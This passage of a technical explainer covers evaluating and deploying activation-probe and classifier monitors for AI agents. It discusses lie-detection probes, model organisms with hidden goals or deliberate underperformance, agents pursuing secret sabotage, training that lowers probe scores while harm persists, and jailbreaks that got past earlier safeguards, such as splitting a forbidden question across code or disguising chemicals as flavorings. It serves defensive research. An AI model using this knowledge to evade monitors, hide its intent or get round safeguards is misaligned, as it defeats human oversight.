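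*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained linear probes to detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets and four language models. Ordinary cross-validation overstated the probes' AUROC by 8.0–16.5 points compared with testing on a dataset the probe had never seen. A classifier could also identify which dataset a prompt came from using the activations, with a score of 96.6%. If most attacks come from a few datasets, a probe can do almost as well by recognising the dataset as by recognising the attack.

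Splitting by source is therefore a good substitute when the builder doesn't know the templates. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trains on four collections of prompts and tests on five others with different phrasing and structure. The builder should also remove duplicates across collections, since public datasets often contain examples copied from one another.

### Compare with trivial baselines

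Even on new tasks, a high score may come from something unrelated to risk. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports this problem in an earlier version of its test. The attacks were single sentences with a median of about 20 words, and the harmless cases were documents of about 120 words, so a classifier could get near-perfect accuracy from length alone. The researchers then placed each attack in the middle of a harmless document to give both classes similar lengths. The inserted sentence still adds some words, so a length-only classifier is worth running again after such a change.

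The baselines on length, step number and word counts should use the same data split as the probe, and a useful baseline must be able to score above chance. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a video model has seen enough to answer a question, compares them with elapsed time and with simple image statistics, which reach an AUROC of 0.58–0.66. It warns against a common baseline, a probe on the model's input layer at the last token. That token is the same in every case, so the baseline's AUROC is always exactly 0.5 and the comparison is uninformative. An input-layer probe at the marker that opens an agent's turn would have the same problem.

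### Refit on shuffled labels

The shuffled-label check that reveals leaks between folds also catches programming mistakes, such as code that selects features using the test labels. To catch these mistakes, the builder has to shuffle all the labels before any step that uses them. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels, a narrower check of whether performance depends on the match between labels and activations.

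One shuffle isn't enough. With 20 safe and 20 unsafe test runs, the AUROC of random scores has a standard deviation of 0.09, so one shuffle could give 0.6 by chance. The average over 100 shuffles should be close to 0.5.

If each step has its own label, the builder can also swap whole label sequences between runs, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) does with sequences in artificial tasks. This keeps the timing of the labels, so if unsafe steps usually come late, the result shows how well a probe can do by tracking the step number. The real probe has to beat that result.

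Shuffling the labels can't reveal that a probe relies on a shortcut such as length. It breaks the labels' link to length as well as to risk, so a probe that relies entirely on length also drops to 0.5.

### Test safe cases about dangerous subjects

A score may respond to a topic instead of to what the agent does. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

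Ordinary traffic contains too few of these cases to reveal the problem, so the builder has to collect or write them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses the NotInject dataset, which consists of harmless prompts full of words typical of injections. For an email agent, good cases would be a newsletter that quotes an injection as a warning, and a user who wants to resign and asks for help with the letter. The second is especially useful because the letter may be identical to the one in the attack.

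The builder should report the false alarm rate on these cases separately, because the overall rate can be acceptable even when the rate for some cases is much higher, as it was for Slack in Gao's test.

### Report recall with an interval

AUROC averages over all false alarm rates, including ones no operator would accept, so it can hide large differences between monitors. *Telling FIBS* tested monitors on agents that secretly pursued a side task. In SHADE-Arena, one of its two test environments, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, and the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions had 97.7%. But at a 1% false alarm rate, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of one agent's sabotage steps than a text monitor running on Kimi K3. The paper set the thresholds on the test data, so a deployed monitor might not keep to a 1% false alarm rate.

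A recall figure also needs a confidence interval. If a monitor catches 14 of 14 unsafe runs, the result supports only a recall above about 81% at 95% confidence, because a monitor with a true recall of 80.7% would catch all 14 one time in 20 (0.807¹⁴ ≈ 0.05). In general, catching all n unsafe runs supports a recall above 0.05^(1/n) at the same confidence.

| Unsafe runs tested | Caught | Measured recall | Recall supported at 95% confidence |
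| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 13 | 93% | above 70% |
| 14 | 14 | 100% | above 81% |
| 29 | 29 | 100% | above 90% |
| 59 | 59 | 100% | above 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | above 84% |
| 299 | 299 | 100% | above 99% |

These figures assume independent runs, and 14 variants of three attacks contain much less information than 14 different attacks. One remedy is to resample whole tasks with replacement 1,000 times, recompute recall each time, and report the middle 95% of the results. This fails when the monitor missed nothing, because every sample then gives 100% recall, so the builder should instead use the formula and count tasks rather than runs.

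Comparisons between monitors also need confidence intervals. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicts when a language model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. Its activation probe had an AUROC 0.033 higher than a measure of the model's uncertainty that takes little compute. With 135 families of problems, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141, so the uncertainty measure may be just as good.

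### Report each kind of risk separately

A monitor that catches 76 of 80 injections and 4 of 20 data leaks has an overall recall of 80%, but its recall is 95% for injections and only 20% for leaks. Adding more injections to the test would raise the overall figure without improving the monitor.

Lie detectors often fail on types of lie they weren't trained on, as Kumar's probes did. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), this happens particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. More varied training may help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on all the domains in the study did about as well on each as the best individual probe. But that result doesn't show how well a probe detects a kind of lie missing from all its training sets, so the builder should hold out one kind of risk at a time from training and report the worst result along with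 the average.

### Apollo's probes for strategic deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained one probe, a logistic regression, on the same factual statements placed after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. It used the activations at every token of the statement except the last five. They trained another probe on role-plays in which a character has a reason either to lie or to tell the truth. In one of their tests, a model at a simulated trading firm trades on an insider tip, and its manager then asks whether it had inside information. McKenzie and colleagues cite the study as showing reliable detection across diverse datasets.

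Later tests were less favourable. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues rebuilt eight published probes, including three of Apollo's. They had three models answer factual questions both as themselves and as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. A person checked the resulting 8,916 answers.

In the basic test, true answers always followed the standard system prompt and false answers always followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the same character's prompt. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer obeyed it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answered either "(13)" or "[11]". The table shows the probes' AUROC for ranking true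 answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Correct answer breaks the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Apollo, one question about being deceptive | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

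The character tests are partly unfair to Apollo. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts what the model normally says as a lie. But a model playing a medieval physician isn't trying to deceive anyone, so a detector of strategic deception could reasonably not flag its answers. Failure on the formatting test is harder to excuse, because that test involves no character. Apollo's two main probes usually scored the wrong answer as more honest, which suggests that they partly measure disobedience.

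The new probe's training data included cases in which the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so the obedient answer was false. Its perfect score on the formatting test is therefore unsurprising, but its 0.976 on the character test is better evidence. Removing known shortcuts may still not be enough. On another model, Gemma 4, one older probe scored almost perfectly on all the shortcut tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt.

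### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. To create the training data, they had GPT-4o invent situations and then write messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They used two steps because asking for examples directly had produced ones that were identifiable from a few telltale words. They also removed ambiguous examples and those that a word-count classifier could label too easily.

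The probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers tested them on six outside datasets with 86 to 2,984 cases each, including medical notes, mental health conversations and tool use. Five of the six came from people rather than a language model, which makes this a stricter test than a random split.

The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to medium-sized language models used as monitors, and they used about a millionth of the computation. But at a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes, about 70% of the probe's alarms would be false. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that a probe like this can serve as a first filter but not as the only monitor.

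The labels make these results somewhat optimistic. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned to predict GPT-4o's labels rather than the actual stakes. Human checks agreed well with those labels, but the researchers also removed ambiguous cases from the test sets, and a deployed monitor will encounter such cases. Later work at Google DeepMind found that several probe designs fail on very long inputs, a weakness these tests could not reveal.

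### Can anyone label deception?

All the tests so far need correct labels. It is easy to establish that an agent sent a letter, but much harder to establish that it meant to deceive someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to create false beliefs to achieve a goal.

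Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without intending to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only a response to the name. To distinguish a reflex from intentional deception, researchers have to vary the situation and check whether the behaviour changes with what the other party believes.

A model may also treat a prompt as fiction. One honesty benchmark gives the model the role of a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. The benchmark labels the answer as dishonest, but the model isn't lying if it is only writing a character who lies.

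Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. If Gemini believes the prompt, calling itself Qwen is an honest mistake.

The most developed reply is to detect something simpler than deception. *Telling FIBS* looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that contradict what the model believes, regardless of its motive. Most of its training labels don't require a theory of the model's mind. For example, if a tool result in the conversation shows that a test failed and the model says that it passed, the transcript is enough to determine the label. The researchers collected 163,016 such transcripts and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, although another language model provided the reference labels for that estimate.

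One way to monitor an agent is to insert a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and fill in the agent's answer once as "Yes" and once as "No". The score is the difference between a probe's readings on the two answers. A probe trained on simple falsehoods can then detect sabotage if the agent represents the answer "No" as false.

Smith and colleagues had considered this approach and objected that whether a statement is a falsehood also depends on what the model believes. The tests in *Telling FIBS* on "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave, support this objection. Each of eight models had a hidden goal and denied it. The probes separated these false denials from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC above 0.90 for five of the models, but only 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. *Telling FIBS*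 presents evidence that this model didn't believe it had the goal, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. That explanation may be right, but a poor score can come from either a bad probe or a bad label, and finding out which takes a separate investigation. Comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny the lie did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908.

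Another reply is to check a model organism's beliefs before using it, as Cooney, Africa and Irving do in *Did you lie?* (2026). They reviewed how seven families of these models had been verified and found support for the concern that some don't hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. They also agree that reading a model's written reasoning isn't an adequate check unless the reasoning is transparent. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes tests on models with verified beliefs in which activation detectors did much worse, while a language model that read the reasoning still did well.

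Poor labels can also make a detector look better than it is. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a meta-analysis, estimates that unverifiable labels raise reported accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. This may be because lies and truths are easier to tell apart in experiments that assign people to lie or tell the truth than they are in real life.

The argument is a serious problem for claims that a probe detects scheming. It matters much less for many agent monitors, because a builder can label whether the agent leaked a file or sent an unrequested letter without knowing why the agent did it. Smith and colleagues themselves suggest that concrete behaviour may be an easier target, though they doubt that success there would carry over to strategic deception.

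### After a change, reset the threshold first

A new model, system prompt, tool or group of users can shift the scores. In *CURA*, for instance, the false alarm rate tripled when the planning model changed. The builder should reset the threshold before considering a new direction, because resetting it requires only safe runs and often fixes the problem.

The monitor with a separation of 2.24 and a threshold at 2.33 has a 1% false alarm rate and 46% recall. If an update raises all scores by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to 9%. If it lowers them by one standard deviation, recall falls to 14%. The AUROC stays at 0.94 in both cases, and moving the threshold by the same amount as the scores restores the original performance.

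A new threshold can't help if safe and unsafe runs now differ along another direction. If that direction has turned by 60 degrees and the noise is equal in all directions, the old weights keep only half the separation between safe and unsafe runs. Recall is then 11%, even with the threshold set to give exactly a 1% false alarm rate.

The builder therefore sets a new threshold on fresh safe runs and measures recall on unsafe runs produced with the changed system. If recall is clearly lower than before, the builder needs to refit the direction and then set the threshold again, because the refit changes the scale of the scores. The refit can start from the existing direction. McKenzie and colleagues continued training their probes on examples from the new setting, and 32 examples were enough to improve them.

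| What changed | Why the scores may move | What to repeat after resetting the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Its activations and its behaviour both change | Recall on new unsafe runs, with newly checked labels |
| System prompt | It affects the activations of all later tokens | Length and keyword baselines, recall |
| Tools | New actions allow new kinds of harm | Recall for each kind of risk, including the new ones |
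| Users | They bring other subjects and languages | Safe cases about dangerous subjects, recall by language |

Labels need to be checked again when the model changes, because another model can respond differently to the same prompt. Smith and colleagues used a test designed to elicit secret lies, in which Gemma 3 27B was pressed to give a one-letter answer to a question about a bioweapon. They found that the model often gave a wrong letter and then openly explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan.

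### Tracking scores on routine traffic

Some changes arrive unannounced, for example when a supplier updates a model or a new customer brings different tasks. A simple weekly routine can reveal them:

1. Record the median and the 90th percentile of the scores of the safe calibration runs, along with the alarm threshold.
2. Each week, calculate the share of runs that score above each of these three marks, for all traffic and for each application.
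3. Compare the shares with their normal ranges, and investigate any that fall outside.
4. Score a fixed set of known unsafe runs, replayed through the current system, to check recall.

With 7,000 independent runs a week and few unsafe ones, three standard errors on either side give these ranges:

| Mark | Expected share above it | Normal range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 50% | 48.2–51.8% |
| 90th percentile | 10% | 8.9–11.1% |
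| Alarm threshold, for a 1% budget | 1% | 0.6–1.4% |

Runs by the same users resemble each other, so the real shares vary more than these ranges suggest. After a few months, the builder can replace the ranges with the observed variation. If all three shares rise, the scores of safe runs have probably shifted and the threshold needs resetting. If only the share above the threshold rises, someone should read the alarms before changing anything, because the cause may be an attack.

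Replaying known unsafe runs is necessary because routine traffic provides almost no information about recall. At a base rate of 0.1%, only about seven of the 7,000 runs are unsafe. A monitor could stop detecting all of them without visibly changing any of the three shares.

### Training against the score

A developer with a working risk score may want to train the agent to get lower scores, but the agent could learn to keep its score low while still misbehaving. Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) warns against such training because it could destroy the tools people need to audit models. Neel Nanda replied in 2026 that research on using a model's internals in training is reasonable.

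*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, tested the warning on three models. The researchers aimed to make two of them less harmful: a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and Mistral 7B, which had never learned to refuse. They aimed to make the third, the reasoning model Qwen3-14B, more honest. The researchers fitted the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. At each training step, the model wrote new answers, the probes scored every token, and the training adjusted the model to lower the scores. A penalty kept its answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model.

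The experiment compared fixed probes with probes that the researchers refitted after every step. With fixed probes, the scores fell until the training had nothing left to correct, but the models still gave harmful answers. The scores of harmful and harmless answers had both dropped below the fixed threshold, although a new probe could still have separated them. The models became much less harmful with the refitted probes, which turned by up to about 90 degrees during training as the activations changed. Qwen's honesty score on a benchmark of answers under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes, while its general abilities stayed the same.

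To check whether monitoring was still possible, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the models trained against refitted probes. The new probes could still detect both harmfulness and honesty. Their AUROC was 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, and 0.98–0.99 for honesty, compared with 0.99.

This is good evidence against an absolute ban, but weaker evidence that the practice is safe. The training lasted only 30 to 50 steps, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. The main check also used existing labelled answers rather than answers written by the trained models. It therefore shows that the models still represent harmfulness in other texts, but not that a probe would detect harm in what the models do next. On the honesty benchmark itself, new probes had an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69–0.72 after it.

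The trained models' answers were also odd. When asked how to make a bomb, Llama gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The models refused outright in at most 1% of cases, and many of their answers, especially Mistral's, were garbled. Lowering the score had made the models less dangerous but hadn't taught them to give good answers.

The fixed-probe result matters most to someone who runs a monitor, because a deployed score usually stays fixed. Once a developer has trained against the score, a fall in alarms is no longer evidence of better behaviour. Choosing whichever of 20 system prompts causes the fewest alarms creates the same problem to a lesser degree. A developer who uses a probe in training should therefore keep a separate monitor, with its own labelled test cases, that is not used for training or model selection. Adversarial research has also shown that activation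 monitors can be evaded, so even a probe kept out of training and model selection should not be the only safeguard.

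## Deciding what an alarm triggers and what it costs

The number of false alarms an operator can accept depends on what each alarm triggers. Two thousand needless log entries a day do little harm, but stopping 2,000 harmless runs a day could make the agent useless.

### Five responses

When the agent is about to send the resignation letter, the monitor can respond in five ways:

- It can log the step for a later investigation, which costs almost nothing but lets the letter go out.
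- It can send the run to a stronger model, which reads it and decides whether the alarm is justified.
- It can ask a person. The user who wanted an out-of-office reply would reject the letter at a glance.
- It can replace the action, for example by saving the letter as a draft, or by telling the agent to reconsider, as *ProbGuard* does.
- It can stop the agent, and the user then loses the rest of the work as well.

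The tolerable false alarm rate is the operator's budget for false alarms, divided by the cost of one false alarm and by the number of safe runs. If a review takes three minutes and the operator pays for ten hours of review a day, reviewers can handle 200 alarms a day. With 10,000 runs a day, almost all of them safe, the tolerable rate is 2%. The other rates in the table are also invented examples. The last column gives the recall of a monitor with a separation of 2.24.

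| Response | What a false alarm costs | Tolerable rate | False alarms a day | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | Storage | 20% | 2,000 | 92% |
| Stronger model | Computation and a short wait | 5% | 500 | 72% |
| Person | Minutes of attention | 2% | 200 | 57% |
| Replace the action | A worse or later result | 1% | 100 | 46% |
| Stop | The user's task | 0.1% | 10 | 20% |

One score can have several thresholds, so that a moderately high value only creates a log entry and a very high one stops the agent.

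The monitor can also wait until the agent tries something irreversible. If only two of an agent's 50 steps send anything, the monitor can check just those two. With independent steps and a 1% false alarm rate per step, the share of safe runs with a false alarm falls from 39% to 2%. This works only if the monitor holds the action until the check is finished and someone has correctly listed which actions are irreversible.

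Alarms can be more frequent when the response to them is milder. When the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flag a request about cybersecurity, for example, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. A rate close to 5% would be much harder to defend if the response were an outright refusal.

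Users need to know when a replacement has happened. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's original plan to make Fable 5 less effective, without telling the user, on requests that could help build frontier models. This would have affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Users who don't know an answer was weakened can't report a false alarm, so the operator loses a source of corrections.

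### The arithmetic of a cascade

If the first stage of a cascade costs c₁ per run, the second costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a share p of all runs, then

average cost = c₁ + p·c₂

overall recall = R₁ × R₂

R₁ is the first stage's recall, and R₂ is the second stage's recall on the unsafe runs it receives.

Suppose a probe uses 0.001 units of compute per run, a language model uses 1 unit, and the probe escalates 5% of runs to the language model. The average is 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.051 units per run, about a twentieth of what the language model would use if it checked every run. If the probe escalates 90% of unsafe runs and the language model flags 95% of those, overall recall is 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. Of 1,000 unsafe runs, the probe misses 100 and the language model misses another 45.

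False alarm rates multiply in the same way. If the language model wrongly flags 1% of the safe runs it receives, the cascade's false alarm rate is about 0.05%. With 10,000 runs a day, 10 of them unsafe, the cascade raises about five false alarms and catches 8.6 unsafe runs, so nearly two thirds of its alarms are correct. If the probe's alarms went straight to reviewers, only 1.8% of them would be correct.

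The second stage can't recover a run that it never receives, whereas a needless escalation costs only one extra check. The first threshold should therefore be low. A probe with normally distributed scores needs a separation of 2.93 to reach 90% recall at a 5% false alarm rate. For that probe, with the second stage's recall fixed at 95%:

| Safe runs escalated | First-stage recall | Overall recall | Average cost |
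| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 43% | 41% | 0.002 |
| 1% | 73% | 69% | 0.011 |
| 5% | 90% | 85.5% | 0.051 |
| 10% | 95% | 90% | 0.101 |
| 20% | 98% | 93% | 0.201 |

Going from 1% to 10% adds 21 percentage points of recall and uses 0.09 more units per run. Going from 10% to 20% uses slightly more additional units than that but adds only three points. The real gains at the bottom of the table are probably even smaller, because the unsafe runs with the lowest probe scores may also be the hardest for the language model to detect.

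A builder who measures the two recalls separately can't multiply them to get the cascade's recall. Suppose the probe escalates 90% of unsafe runs and the language model catches 95% of all unsafe runs. The cascade catches 90% if the probe also misses every run the model misses, but only 85% if the probe escalates all of those runs. The builder has to run both stages on the same unsafe cases to find out where in that range the cascade falls.

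Some designs, like the pairing of a probe and Gemini that Kramár and colleagues tested, also skip the second stage for very high scores.

### Probes against partly retrained models

The first stage can be something other than a probe. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several candidates at Anthropic for detecting prompts that ask for help with biological weapons (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). They trained the candidates on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test cases were about 4,000 generated prompts and 2,500 from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

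The linear probes used the activations of the model they monitored. Another monitor used a copy of that model's last layer, retrained as a classifier, and shared all the earlier layers with the model. The researchers compared both with separate, smaller language models from the same family. They measured performance as the area under the recall curve for false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to low rates.

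| Detector | Computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the mean of all tokens | 0.1% | Below a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Probe, highest exponential moving average | 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on the last token of an added question | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as a separate model costing 25% |

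Several of these costs, including those of the moving-average probe and the retrained layer, are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the models' architecture secret. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement.

The retrained layer is the better detector, but the probe can be the better first stage because it uses less compute. If the second stage uses as much compute as the guarded model and the operator's total budget is 5% of that, the operator can escalate 4.9% of prompts with the probe as the first stage, but only 0.75% with the retrained layer. Cunningham and colleagues found that the moving-average probe was the best first stage for budgets below 5%. With either first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth as much compute as the largest classifier, with no significant loss of performance.

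Some cascades did slightly better than the largest classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so a low first threshold screens out more of the second stage's false alarms than of its correct alarms.

None of these tests included an attacker who was trying to beat the probe. The red-teamers had attacked other models without knowing about these detectors. An attacker who gets past the first stage never faces the second, so a cascade may lose more under attack than on a fixed test set. The comparison may also be unfair to the small separate models, which could have improved with more training data.

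### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic addressed both problems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026. The system blocks jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its predecessor used separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's response. Attackers got past both by scattering a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and having the model put it together, or by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings" so that the response looked harmless on its own.

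The researchers replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. This made the system harder to attack but required about 50% more compute. They then built a cascade of two language models, the first about a third the size of the second, and finally replaced the smaller one with a linear probe.

The probe takes the activations of all layers, joined into one feature vector, and computes a weighted sum at every token. In training, the researchers average these sums over a sliding window of 16 tokens, which worked better than smaller or larger windows.

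As in *TRACES*, the labels describe only the whole text, so the researchers also have to keep the harmless opening of a harmful exchange from getting high scores. Each position t therefore counts in the training error with the weight

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at that position, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ, which was 1 here, sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. If the averaged scores at four positions are −3, −3, −3 and 2, the last position gets 98% of the weight and the others 0.7% each. In a harmful exchange, the opening can therefore keep its low scores almost without penalty. In a harmless one, the same weights put nearly all of the penalty on the false alarm at the end. These weights depend on how suspicious a position looks, whereas those in *TRACES* depend on how late it comes.

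The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The probe did better than the smaller language model and almost as well as the larger one. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, and more succeeded when it used fewer layers or when the researchers left out the averaging or the weighting. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the language models did.

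Because the probe's errors overlapped less with the larger language model's than the two language models' errors did with each other, the final system combines them. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the final score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of traffic. If all of those refusals came from escalated exchanges, the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

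| System | Computation, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refused on real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

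The cost formula reproduces the savings. In the cascade of two language models, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of the second stage, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, as the paper reports. With a nearly free probe as the first stage and 5.5% escalation, the average cost is 0.055, about an eighth of the two-model cascade's. The saving is about 40-fold relative to the exchange classifier, which also ran on an older, more expensive model.

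The refusal rate is less of an improvement than the abstract suggests. The paper compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for its system, but Anthropic's newer version of that system refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems also refused less than the final one. The rates come from different periods of traffic.

A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one, after 30 hours. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. One discovery is too few to rank the systems. If attempts were independent, 198,000 of them at the oldest system's rate would have produced 3.7 discoveries on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final system's difference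 from the two intermediate systems could easily be due to chance.

The paid red-teamers had also failed to get such detailed answers to all eight questions past the cascade of two language models. Experts outside that programme later succeeded, with substantial effort and automated tools. The cascade's developers found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, so a builder needs to test the whole path from the score to the blocked response.

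### How many operations a probe takes

To show how little a probe costs, *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives an estimate for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. A probe on all layers needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, so with 46 layers of 4,096 activations it takes

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token

or about 377,000. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, which makes about 8 billion for the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. By this estimate, even that small model takes about 21,000 times as much computation as the probe.

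The published dimensions are wrong for this model. The architecture section of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists parameter counts but not the number of layers or their width. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study that recorded activations from every layer of the model, reports 62 layers with a width of 5,376. The older Gemma 2 27B does have 46 layers, but *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) gives their width as 4,608, so the published dimensions don't match either model.

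With the correct dimensions, the probe takes 2 × 62 × 5,376 = 666,624 operations per token, 77% more than the published estimate. The conclusion still holds, because Gemma 3 4B takes about 12,000 times as much computation as the probe, and Gemma 3 27B itself, with 25.6 billion parameters outside its embeddings, takes about 77,000 times as much.

### What Anthropic runs

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a similar cascade against cyberattacks. A probe screens all traffic and escalates what it flags to a trained language model, whose verdict is combined with the probe's. Anthropic gave extra weight to long agent tasks in the training data because these can enable widespread abuse. The monitor still targets misuse by the user, so it does not cover an agent that sends a resignation letter on its own initiative.

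The developers decide which requests to block partly by who benefits from them. The cascade lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, which mostly helps defenders, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more. Security professionals can apply to have some blocks removed. This also helps the operator reduce false alarms, because a request from a verified defender is less likely to be malicious than the same request from a stranger.

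For Fable 5, Anthropic set the classifiers to trigger on requests that it knew were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" much larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic later explained that it can adjust the margin to be more confident of catching harmful requests. The reasoning is the same as for a low first threshold, but users feel the effect when the final decision is this cautious. In September, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1's safeguards block the same kinds of exchange as Fable 5's but allow vulnerability discovery in source code.

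Outside testers had limited success against Opus 5's safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the test tasks, using prompts tailored to that task. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. An automated attacker from Gray Swan made 150 attempts at each task and failed at all of them. These results are useful, but they involved far less human effort than the 1,736 hours spent on the system for Sonnet 4.5.

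### What OpenAI runs

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations. They run on two versions of the model, Sol and Terra, and OpenAI writes that they can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it. According to OpenAI, the cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Because some of the blocked activity is harmless, users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

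OpenAI's internal monitoring is closer to an alarm on an agent's own behaviour. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes activation classifiers that run on every token the model produces. They escalate suspicious activity to automated investigators that use increasing amounts of computation. The investigators examine the agent's tool actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.

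OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This procedure can contain a training run that lasts for days, but an agent with an email account can send a message before the hour is up. Stopping the resignation letter would require a check before the agent clicks "Send".

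OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation of the activity it covers. The activation classifiers should use very little computation, so the investigators probably account for almost all of the increase, and its size depends on how much activity is escalated to them. If they used as much computation on an escalated case as the agent had used, a 20% increase would mean that a fifth of all activity was escalated. If they used ten times as much, it would mean that 2% was escalated.

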